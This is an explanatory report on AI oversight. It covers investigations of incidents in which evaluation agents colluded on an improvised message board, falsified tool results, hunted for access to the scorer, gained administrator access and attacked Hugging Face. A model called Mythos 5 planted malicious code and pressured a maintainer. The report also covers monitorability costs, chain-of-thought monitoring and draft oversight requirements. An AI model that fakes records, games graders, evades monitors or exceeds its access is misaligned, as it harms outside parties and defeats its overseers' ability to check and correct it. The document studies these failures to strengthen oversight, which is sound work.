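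A developer can make falsification much harder by recording actions outside the machine that the agent controls. A network gateway can log every connection, and software on the physical host can log every process. The agent's credentials should let it add log entries but never change or delete them. OpenAI has since added more host-level sensors and network controls designed so that a compromised workload can't alter them. An agent could still attack these systems, but it would have to falsify several independent records consistently.

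### What the Hugging Face investigators had

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had more evidence than outsiders have usually received. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, all containing the raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, the investigators received a larger set, which came from a simple search for every agent that had used the board. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have left out this finding,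 one of its most important.

| Record | Problem |
|---|---|
| Time of each action | Transcripts had only approximate start and end times |
| Transcripts | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset |
| Tool results | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified ones |
| Earlier message board | OpenAI switched to a fresh system on 6 July, and investigators saw no messages from before then |
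| Main message board | OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it |
| Main model | Nobody could run it |

The missing times are an example of information that is easy to record but hard to reconstruct later. Investigators searched the transcripts for times that an agent happened to see, such as the date in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. Agents could often see these dates only because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have. When METR tested the method on 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. A log that staff can't search or assemble quickly is little more useful to an investigation than no log. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls, so at least some of the data existed, but it told the investigators that doing the same for every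 action was not feasible in the time available.

The earlier message board may also have survived. OpenAI's report states that the company preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline on 5 July. The messages could help explain how the agents learned to cooperate, because they date back to 12 May.

Investigators depended on the agents' written reasoning mainly to explain motives. From the actions alone, the break-in looks like an attempt to steal answers, and OpenAI's report describes it that way. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and for around 60 this seemed to be the main motive. They were trying to defeat a check of their transcripts that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. Hiding the answers better would not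 have removed that motive. However, many agents also wanted answers, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

People could not read this much material in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read it. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. METR found no deliberate deception, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

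The agents' reasoning explained the incident, but other records exposed it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual requests on OpenAI's network. On 20 July, the companies linked these requests to the break-in when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's logs also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise what its agents had done.

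Earlier records had not been enough to prevent agents from running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 27 June, two weeks before the first commands, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the same kind of evaluation. They worked out that agents were using an internal software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Better logging would not have changed that decision. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

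### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Two weeks later, on 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. As at OpenAI, the first warning came from network activity, even though the models' reasoning contained signs of what they were doing.

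In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). AISI could still run this model, whereas METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation and watched what the model did.

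In the original incident, Mythos 5 had reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. An investigator with only the transcript might have accepted this as an honest mistake. In the reruns, the model often gave the same explanation but supported it with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The targets in the reruns really were simulated, which complicates the evidence. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues show why investigators need the model as well as its transcripts, so that they can test its stated reasons by experiment.

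AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests. It had caught the July attacks from the traffic they produced, and real-time monitoring gives staff a chance to stop an agent earlier.

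### What an investigation needs

The most useful records answer different questions, and the Hugging Face incident provides an example of each.

| Record | Question it helps answer | Example from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and their rewards | Did training encourage the behaviour? | One agent copied a hidden reference program during training and received a positive reward |
| Reward code and grader settings | What did the system really reward? | Agents tried to deceive a transcript check that OpenAI apparently did not run |
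| Versions of data and tasks | Could the agent have succeeded honestly? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board |
| Checkpoints | When did the behaviour begin, and does it recur? | Outside investigators could not run the main model |
| Tool records | What happened, and in what order? | Investigators had to estimate the time of each action |
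| Permissions and approvals | What could the agent do, and who let it continue? | Many agents shared one credential for the software store |

The shared credential also made it harder to work out who did what. A server that identifies users by their credentials can't tell apart thousands of agents using the same one. Giving each run its own credential is a small change that improves both security and record-keeping.

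The stored training rollouts were particularly valuable. OpenAI reviewed millions of them and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the main model. Agents had also begun to share data through improvised channels during training, long before the break-in. A company that kept only the final model could have observed this behaviour but could not have traced how it grew.

The Decoder reports that METR would also like investigators to be able to run ablation tests, in which they remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests are the most direct way to check a suspected cause, but they require the most extensive record-keeping. Investigators need the exact data, the reward code, a checkpoint from before the suspected cause, and enough computing power to repeat the training.

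### What it costs to store

Text takes up very little space. At about four bytes per token, a billion tokens take about 4 GB. Activations are another matter. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token, stored at two bytes per number:

10⁹ tokens × 100 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes = 1.6 PB

The activations take about 400,000 times as much space as the text. A standard transformer of this shape has around 80 billion weights, so a checkpoint takes about 160 GB. Together, the text and the checkpoint take one ten-thousandth of the space of the activations. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the activations would cost about $33,000 a month, compared with a little over $3 for the text and the checkpoint.

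Recomputing the activations from the text and the exact weights takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. A graphics processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 110 hours. Very long transcripts take more computation per token because attention covers more text, but an investigator seldom needs the activations for every token. Keeping the text and checkpoints and recomputing activations when needed is therefore much cheaper than storing the activations.

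The Hugging Face transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, all 1,300 would take about 26 GB and fit on a memory stick. Storage costs are therefore a poor excuse for deleting such transcripts.

Checkpoints from the middle of training take up more storage because, to resume training, a developer also needs the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that determine the next update. With common settings, this raises the size of the example checkpoint from 160 GB to about 1.1 TB. A hundred of them would take 113 TB. A company that can train such a model can afford to store that much, but someone will eventually propose deleting the checkpoints to free up space.

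Recomputation has strict limits:

- It can't restore text that nobody saved. METR estimated that container resets had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, including the agents' own memory of it. One agent puzzled over messages that it had evidently written but couldn't remember sending.
- Long-running agents often replace their earlier history with a summary to make room. Unless the scaffolding saves the full text first, an investigator can't reconstruct what the agent had read before that point.
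- It fails without the exact weights, as with the vector messages described earlier.
- A web page may have changed, and a server may no longer have the same flaw. An investigator can feed the saved tool results back to the model, but if it makes a different call this time, there may be nothing suitable to answer it.

Small differences in hardware and rounding also slightly change the numbers a model computes. This rarely matters for reading activations, but when the model generates text, it can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the rerun then diverges from the original. Overseers therefore need the original transcript to know what the model did, because a rerun only shows what it tends to do.

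### Good reasons to keep less

Transcripts often contain medical details, legal advice, trade secrets or passwords. Data protection law in Europe requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it. Many hospitals, banks and law firms use AI under zero-retention contracts, in which the provider promises not to store prompts or outputs after answering. These customers have good reason to insist on such terms, because the provider can't later leak or hand over data it hasn't stored.

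Stored records can also help an attacker. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. An incident archive full of working credentials would be at least as useful to an intruder, so companies should revoke exposed credentials at once and remove them from the copies of the archive that most staff can read.

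Trade secrets limit what companies show outsiders. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Restricting publication does not require deleting anything, and the investigators could still read the unredacted transcripts.

Several compromises would preserve most of the value for investigations:

| Compromise | What it protects | Remaining weakness |
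|---|---|---|
| The customer keeps the full log in its own encrypted storage | The provider holds no readable copy | The customer may delete it or refuse access |
| The provider keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint of each log | It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but can show later whether someone altered the customer's copy | It can't replace a missing log |
| The provider keeps tool names, times and permissions for longer than the text | Most private content disappears early | The reasons for an action disappear with it |
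| The system deletes text after a set period unless a monitor raises an alarm | Ordinary conversations do not accumulate | Misconduct that nobody notices in time is lost |

How long logs are kept matters a great deal. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were involved in the break-in, 69 days after the first message on the earlier board. Automatic deletion after 30 days would already have erased the first five weeks of logs. Keeping them for three months would have been enough in this case, but misconduct that a model hides more carefully could take longer to discover.

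The privacy argument is also much weaker for a company's own training and testing, where there is usually no customer data to protect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were working on benchmark tasks. Developers can reasonably keep training and testing records for longer than customers' conversations, and these records are the most likely to show how a model came to misbehave.

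### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants or decide who receives credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after it reaches the market.

The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result under the human oversight rules in Article 14. For other systems, the article does not specify whether a log must include tool calls or reasoning.

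Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, so logs held by a tool on another company's server may fall outside it. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system and control its logs.

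These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, neither article binds any company yet.

Neither would have helped much with the incidents of July 2026, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Six months is still a sensible minimum for such work, since it would have covered the whole Hugging Face incident, from the first message in May to the investigators' last visit in August.

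### Restoring the record

Most logging is easy to restore for future activity. The scaffolding and tools can record calls without changing anything the model reads, so a developer only has to change settings or add ordinary software. A provider can also start giving customers or auditors access to the reasoning it withholds. Restoring logs takes more work if an outside company refuses to log what its tool does, because the developer then has to replace the tool. A model that learned to rely on the old tool during reinforcement learning may also need more post-training to use the new one well.

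A record of past events usually can't be restored once every copy is gone. Retraining a model from an old checkpoint can produce similar behaviour, but it can't show which rollout first taught the original model to cheat. Sometimes another organisation has part of the missing evidence, as Hugging Face did. In an afternoon, OpenAI could start recording the exact time of every tool call, but it can't recover the records of its agents' activity that were lost in the container resets.

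## The cost of preserving monitorability, and whether to pay it

Keeping a system readable usually has drawbacks, such as longer reasoning, an older model or slower communication between agents. The monitorability tax is the performance, speed or money a developer gives up to keep a system monitorable. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) argues that the right policy depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society. Companies might accept a small tax voluntarily, but they probably won't accept a large one unless a government makes them.

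### What is known about its size

OpenAI measured one form of the monitorability tax in December 2025. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks, and ran them at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared how monitorable they were when they scored equally on science, mathematics and programming tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the scores of a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

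The smaller model needs more computing power than the large one does at low effort. If the developer would otherwise have used that extra computing power to let the large model reason for longer, the tax is instead a slightly lower score. OpenAI calls this loss small, but it trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was clearly out of line with the others. The tests also resembled the training tasks, and the comparison left out how long users have to wait.

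The repair experiments by Anwar and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many extra tokens more complete reasoning requires. When they repaired GPT-OSS-120B after length-penalty training, the first 0.06 gained in legibility and completeness added 85 tokens to the median length, and the next 0.04 added another 257. Two settings on one model are thin evidence, but they suggest that a developer can recover much of the lost detail with few extra tokens.

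Developers also give up efficiency when they avoid latent reasoning. The experiments described earlier allow some rough comparisons:

| Design avoided | Measured advantage | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the middle layers twice | 6.8 to 18% less training compute | Fitted curves from SMELT |
| Feeding vectors from one token to the next | A standard model with about 1.7 times the training compute still scored 3 points lower | A billion-parameter model on school arithmetic |
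| Reasoning in invented tokens | 8 to 12 times fewer tokens, for 1 to 2 points of accuracy | An eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science |

The gain from unreadable tokens is probably smaller than the figure in the last row. The length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B made ordinary written reasoning 3.5 times shorter with little loss of accuracy, so some of the saving may come from shorter reasoning alone. None of these figures comes from a model of Astra's size, and OpenAI has not said what, if anything, Astra gained from looping.

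Records are cheap to store. At the price used earlier, a hundred checkpoints from the middle of training would cost about $2,300 a month. Staff time probably costs more. Redwood Research estimates that setting up reliable checks on graders would take a couple of person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the scale. Reading the records can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of computing credits, but a company has that expense only when it has something to investigate.

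The developer can also spend compute on extra reasoning only when it wants a closer look. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the new reasoning. Monitors did better, especially when the original reasoning was short. They improved less if they saw only the model's reply, so this low-compute method works best when the model continues to reason in text. The results are preliminary.

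### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Suppose a company can give its coding tasks to a large model that uses 100 billion weights per token or a small one that uses 25 billion. Writing or reading a token takes about two operations per weight. A monitor the size of the small model reads everything. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Large model, longer reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
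|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Tasks solved | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| Operations for writing | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations for monitoring | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Misconduct caught | 60% | 68% | 85% |

The small model solves as many tasks as the large model does with short reasoning, but uses twice as much computation to write its text. The monitor also has eight times as much text to read, so the total computation is 3.2 times as high. Users also wait longer, because even if the small model writes each token three times as fast, it takes 2.7 times as long to finish.

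If 10¹⁵ operations cost 4 cents, choosing the small model adds 22 cents to each task. Suppose serious misconduct occurs in one task in 10,000. Catching 85% of cases instead of 60% then means catching one more case in every 40,000 tasks, at an added cost of $8,800. That is worth paying to prevent the deletion of a customer's database, but not to catch a badly written test. A sensible company would use the small model for the tasks where misconduct could do the most damage and the large one for the rest.

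### Why a developer may pay too little

The calculation changes if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose each extra case caught would prevent $50,000 of damage, but only $5,000 of it would fall on the company. Paying $8,800 to catch each one would then benefit society but lose the company money. Readable systems also benefit people other than their owners, since competitors, governments and outside researchers can learn from what one company finds in its models' reasoning.

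Competition makes the problem worse. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the commercial appeal of recurrent depth as getting more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. For example, two developers might each earn 10 while both keep their models readable. If one switches to latent reasoning, it earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both switch, each earns 8, because neither has an advantage and both have more incidents they can't explain. Each developer earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if neither had switched. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

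Monitorability that would cost little to preserve at the design stage can also become expensive to restore later, because customers get used to a certain speed and price and engineers build tools around how the model works. The safety researcher Alex Mallen warned in September 2026 that once groups of agents communicate in vectors, returning to natural language would be a huge cost for AI companies. By then, a company would have to retrain models and replace working products, when at the design stage it only needed to choose a different architecture.

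Developers have their own reasons to preserve monitorability. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress, because a company can't safely give more power to agents it can't check. He also writes that when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise that reasoning, and secondarily to prevent competitors from copying the model. Users lost something they might have valued, so OpenAI had already accepted a small monitorability tax in 2024.

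### The argument of September 2026

The reports about Astra's architecture started a public argument about whether readable reasoning is worth protecting, with some of the sharpest disagreement among people connected with OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called reading the chain of thought "an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety" because it was bound to be fragile. Achiam thought past efforts to protect it were worthwhile, but objected to making legible reasoning a principle. Achiam believes that any strategy built on that principle will eventually fail, and that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique is about as bad a choice as one could make.

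Recent evidence supports the claim that monitorability is brittle. Within six months, results from Astra contradicted OpenAI's reassuring March findings on controllability, and OpenAI expects the decline to continue. But Bakker and Anwar improved monitorability in all three of their damaged models, and in OpenAI's tests Astra could not hide a secret maths problem from a monitor that read everything and was looking for one.

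Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if a tool is useful now and has no replacement, its eventual failure is no reason to break it early. Shavit also pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, that measures how far overseers can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. This reply answers the case for giving up readable reasoning now, but not Achiam's warning about the long term, which supporters of the method largely share. When Korbak and colleagues announced their 2025 position paper, they called chain-of-thought monitoring a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence, and hoped to use the extra time to study capable models and practise other safety techniques. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the value of a few more years of partial visibility.

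Another OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon, agreed with Achiam that reading the chain of thought will eventually stop working. Roon argued that developers should preserve monitorability by whatever method. He expected the real solution to come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as those that read the chain of thought, and added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team.

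Greenblatt did not expect strong, working interpretability within a year, and pointed out that roon's prediction could come true just because chain-of-thought monitoring got worse. Suppose a monitor reading the chain of thought catches 80% of misconduct today and one reading activations catches 40%. If the chain-of-thought monitor's rate falls to 30%, the activation monitor becomes the better one without having improved. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the idea that interpretability makes readable reasoning unnecessary "total bullshit". He considers the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability.

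Greenblatt and Nanda have the stronger argument for now. The UK study from May 2026 also concluded that ambitious interpretability methods were too immature, and other replacements are at an even earlier stage. For example, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI model on many experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions such as whether that model deliberately underperforms. This is a research plan, published with steps for testing whether it can work. Losing written reasoning could also make a replacement harder to build, because the most successful attempts to decode latent reasoning used models that had learned their steps from written solutions.

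Interpretability and readable text can also work together. Pachocki hopes to combine them by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. draganover reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing a move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. That is a good reason to fund alternatives now, but not to abandon chain-of-thought monitoring, which works best today.

Some people would go much further than Shavit and rule out any trade of monitorability for performance. Hashim describes a view that no company should take any step that weakens readable reasoning, and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability. An absolute rule is easier to defend than a series of small compromises. Taken literally, however, it would forbid much ordinary progress, because a base model that predicts text better can also do more reasoning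 without writing it down. A rule against particular architectures would be narrower and much easier to follow.

### The danger of relying on it too much

Achiam's warning is most convincing as an argument about overreliance. Suppose a monitor that reads only actions catches 60% of sabotage attempts, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 95%. A company trusts the second figure and lets its agents change important systems overnight without human approval. Two model generations later, the reasoning reveals almost nothing, so the monitor catches only 60% again, but the agents still have their permissions. The company is now in more danger than if it had never been able to read the reasoning, because in that case it would not have given the agents so much freedom.

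OpenAI shows signs of this dependence. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. Korbak wrote in September that it was a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy with no good substitute. OpenAI also acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch covert attempts by Astra to underperform. These admissions make it less likely that a decline in monitorability will go unnoticed, but they don't guarantee that the company would respond by taking permissions away from agents that customers and staff depend on.

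Giving up readable reasoning would not solve this problem, because the company would immediately have to rely on the 60% monitor. It could instead set each agent's permissions according to what the other monitors would catch on their own, and treat readable reasoning as an additional safeguard. This makes the tax harder to justify commercially, because readable reasoning would give the company earlier warnings and better investigations but would not let it give its agents more freedom.

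### Proposals for coordination

Delaney and colleagues compare three forms of coordination:

| Form | How it could work | When it is most likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Leading companies all commit to keeping reasoning monitorable | The tax is low |
| Domestic policy | A government requires monitorable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models, or buys only models that have it | The tax is too high for voluntary restraint, but most competitors are in one country |
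| International agreement | Governments adopt compatible rules and check compliance | Developers could otherwise gain by moving abroad, or foreign competitors could overtake them |

Government purchasing rules are a useful middle course because they reward monitorable models without banning others. An international agreement would be the hardest option to achieve. Whichever option is chosen, Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps that make sense even if nobody knows the size of the monitorability tax: developers should publish monitorability results, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the current one is replaced.

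The industry already has some voluntary norms. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, "all else equal". It suggested that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That is an easy case, and the norm gives little guidance when the gain is large, which is when competitors are most tempted to switch. The Forum also says that other considerations may override the norm.

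If developers published comparable measurements, each would have some assurance that its competitors were also preserving monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) argues that without such evidence, each may hesitate to accept the monitorability tax. It proposes that developers report whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how legible and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much better monitoring works with the reasoning than with actions alone. No leading developer reports all of this, but each item has been reported by at least one of them, so the proposal is practical.

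Disclosure may not be enough to change what companies do. OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may be too weak. In the system card that reported the decline, OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give a number for that limit, so competitors have little to match.

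One of the policy paper's three authors became less confident in the whole project while working on it, partly because readable reasoning might turn out to be much less efficient than latent reasoning. The team asked an informal group of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reached human-level general ability. The median answer was ten times, but the researchers disagreed enormously. The author suspected that companies would abandon readable reasoning if latent reasoning were much more than three times as efficient. Passages from OpenAI's o3 model also suggested that reinforcement learning could make written reasoning hard to understand even without a new architecture.

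The author also worried that coordination could backfire. If companies held back from latent reasoning only briefly before the agreement collapsed, they might all apply enormous computing power to it at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. The author still thought readable reasoning was probably worth preserving, but less clearly so than before.

The measured savings in training compute are well below the author's threefold threshold, while the savings in tokens exceed it, though so far only in small models. An agreement is therefore more promising now than the survey suggested, but it would be harder to reach once someone demonstrates a large gain in a leading model. Stating in advance what would end the agreement could also reduce the risk of a sudden rush. The Frontier Model Forum would keep its preference for written reasoning until interpretability gives similar insight. Davies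 and Bearman would reconsider the effort if reading the reasoning no longer worked better than monitoring actions alone, either because the reasoning had become uninformative or because other methods had caught up.

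## Writing oversight requirements before training

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the industry's preference for written reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report about Astra's architecture was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But no published norm specified how much looping was too much or who would measure it, so nobody could show whether OpenAI had violated it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, saying this would take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

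Such a specification would consist of oversight requirements. An oversight requirement is a testable statement of what overseers must be able to observe in the finished system, and it is fixed before training.

### The parts of a testable requirement

Requirements engineering, the practice of specifying what a product must do before it is built, has long had methods for avoiding vague wording. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists being unambiguous, feasible and verifiable among the qualities each requirement should have. Volere, a widely used template, adds a "fit criterion", a measurement that settles whether the product meets the requirement. For "the display must be easy to read", the criterion might be "nine out of ten nurses read the dose correctly from two metres away".

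"Our agents must stay monitorable" needs the same treatment. A testable version has six parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | A monitor detects when the agent disables a security control |
| Threshold | It catches 95% of cases and flags at most 1% of ordinary sessions |
| Test | Evaluators stage 300 cases that the training team has never seen |
| Date | Before staff start using the model |
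| Responsible person | The head of safety |
| Consequence of failure | The agent gets no access to live systems |

The threshold needs to specify both the share of misconduct a monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, because a monitor that flags every session catches all the misconduct but clears none of the innocent cases. Combining the two rates into one score can hide large differences between monitors. Under the formula in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which multiplies the rates, a monitor that catches 95% of misconduct and clears 85% of innocent cases scores 0.81, and so does one that catches 82% and clears 99%. The first would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms, and the second would miss more than three times as much misconduct.

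The company also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the model fails a requirement. After months of training, with customers waiting, almost any test result can look like a reason for further study instead of a reason to stop.

### Test access in electronics

Chip designers faced a similar problem decades ago. A chip stores much of its internal state in memory cells, but test equipment can reach only the pins on the outside. To check the highest bit of a 20-bit counter, an engineer who can only let the chip run must wait 524,288 clock cycles. Designers therefore add a switch to each memory cell. In test mode, the switches connect the cells into a chain, so the engineer can shift in any starting state, run the chip for one cycle and shift out the result. For the counter, this takes 41 cycles. The switches take up space and slow the chip slightly, but designers accept these drawbacks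 to get test access, much as AI developers accept drawbacks to get monitorability.

Circuit boards became harder to test in the 1980s as a side effect of other improvements. Components became so small and closely packed that probes could no longer reach many of the connections between chips. Manufacturers agreed on a new way to test these connections, which the engineering association IEEE published in 1990 as standard 1149.1, usually called JTAG. Chips that follow the standard have test cells beside their pins, and engineers reach these cells through a small dedicated port.

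Chip companies also set targets that they can check before manufacture. One is fault coverage, the share of modelled faults that the planned tests would detect, which engineers estimate by simulating the design. A team that aims for 99% and reaches 94% can still add more test access to the design.

AI developers can do something similar with opaque serial depth, which they can calculate before training. Unlike a faulty chip, however, a faulty model can learn during training to look sound to a monitor. Developers therefore need requirements that cover training and the finished model as well as the design.

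### Four kinds of requirement

| Kind | Example | Earliest check | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A limit on opaque serial depth | Before pretraining | Reinforcement learning turns the reasoning into private shorthand |
| Process | No reward code reads the reasoning | Before each training environment goes into use | A better base model does more work without writing |
| Finished system | A minimum detection rate | Once there is a checkpoint to test | The model misbehaves in a way that nobody staged |
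| Records | The company keeps rollouts and tool logs for three years | From the first day of training | Harm occurs before anyone examines the logs |

OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so Astra would have met a reasonable design requirement. It would probably also have met a requirement on the training process, because OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning took place. Even so, monitors learned less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's. Only a requirement on the finished system would have made that decline a failure.

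A company that tests only the finished system discovers a bad architecture only after paying for pretraining. It may also misread a good result. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, training against a monitor made a coding model's reasoning more complete but the monitor less accurate. Keeping the reasoning away from graders makes later test results more trustworthy. If something still goes wrong, the records help investigators identify the requirement that the company broke or should have written.

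### A specification for an imaginary training run

Suppose a company plans to train a coding agent called Kestrel, and its board approves the specification below before pretraining begins. The specification covers every model trained from the same base, including prototypes the company does not plan to release. The thresholds are illustrative. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, also uses placeholders for many details. It starts with cheap preliminary tests.

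| No. | Requirement | Test and date | Responsible | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | The whole agent, including its memory, has at most 1.5 times the opaque serial depth of a named public model | Calculate the depth from the final code before pretraining, and again after any change to the architecture | Head of pretraining | Pretraining does not start or continue |
| 2. Design | Agents store memories and send messages only as text | An engineer from another team inspects the scaffolding before agent training | Head of agent software | The team removes the vector channel |
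| 3. Process | No grader or reward code receives the reasoning | Change only the reasoning in 1,000 rollouts per environment and check that the grader's input stays identical, before first use and then weekly | Head of post-training | The team withdraws the environment; if graders saw the reasoning in over 0.1% of all rollouts, it returns to a clean checkpoint |
| 4. Finished system | The model's time horizon without written reasoning is at most 10 minutes | Use newly written maths problems after pretraining and after each tenth of reinforcement learning | Head of evaluation | Training pauses until the model passes requirement 5 |
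| 5. Finished system | For each type of severe misconduct, the working monitor misses at most 8 of 300 staged cases; it flags at most 1% of ordinary sessions | Test before staff use the model and again before release | Head of safety | The agent gets no access to live systems |
| 6. Finished system | The agent acts without human approval only where a monitor that sees actions alone also meets the limits in requirement 5 | Test on the same dates | Head of security | A person approves each such action |
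| 7. Records | The company keeps rollouts, rewards, grader versions, checkpoints and exact tool-call times until three years after the model's last use | Each month, someone outside the team reconstructs a random rollout within one working day | Head of infrastructure | Training pauses until the reconstruction succeeds |

To request an exception, the responsible person applies in writing, stating the reason, the added risk and how the company would reverse the change. The head of safety and a board member with no role in the training run must both agree. If the head of safety is the applicant, a second board member takes their place. The exception expires after 30 days, and the company informs its outside auditor within two days. Requirement 7 has no exceptions because deleted records cannot be restored.

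The company halts training and all internal use if the monitor misses more than 60 of 300 staged cases of any type, or if an agent alters its own records. Any safety engineer on duty can order the halt without asking permission. Work resumes only from a checkpoint that passes requirement 5.

Requirement 3 checks the grader's input rather than its verdict because a language model grader can change its verdict at random. If the input stays identical when the reasoning changes, the grader can't be reading the reasoning.

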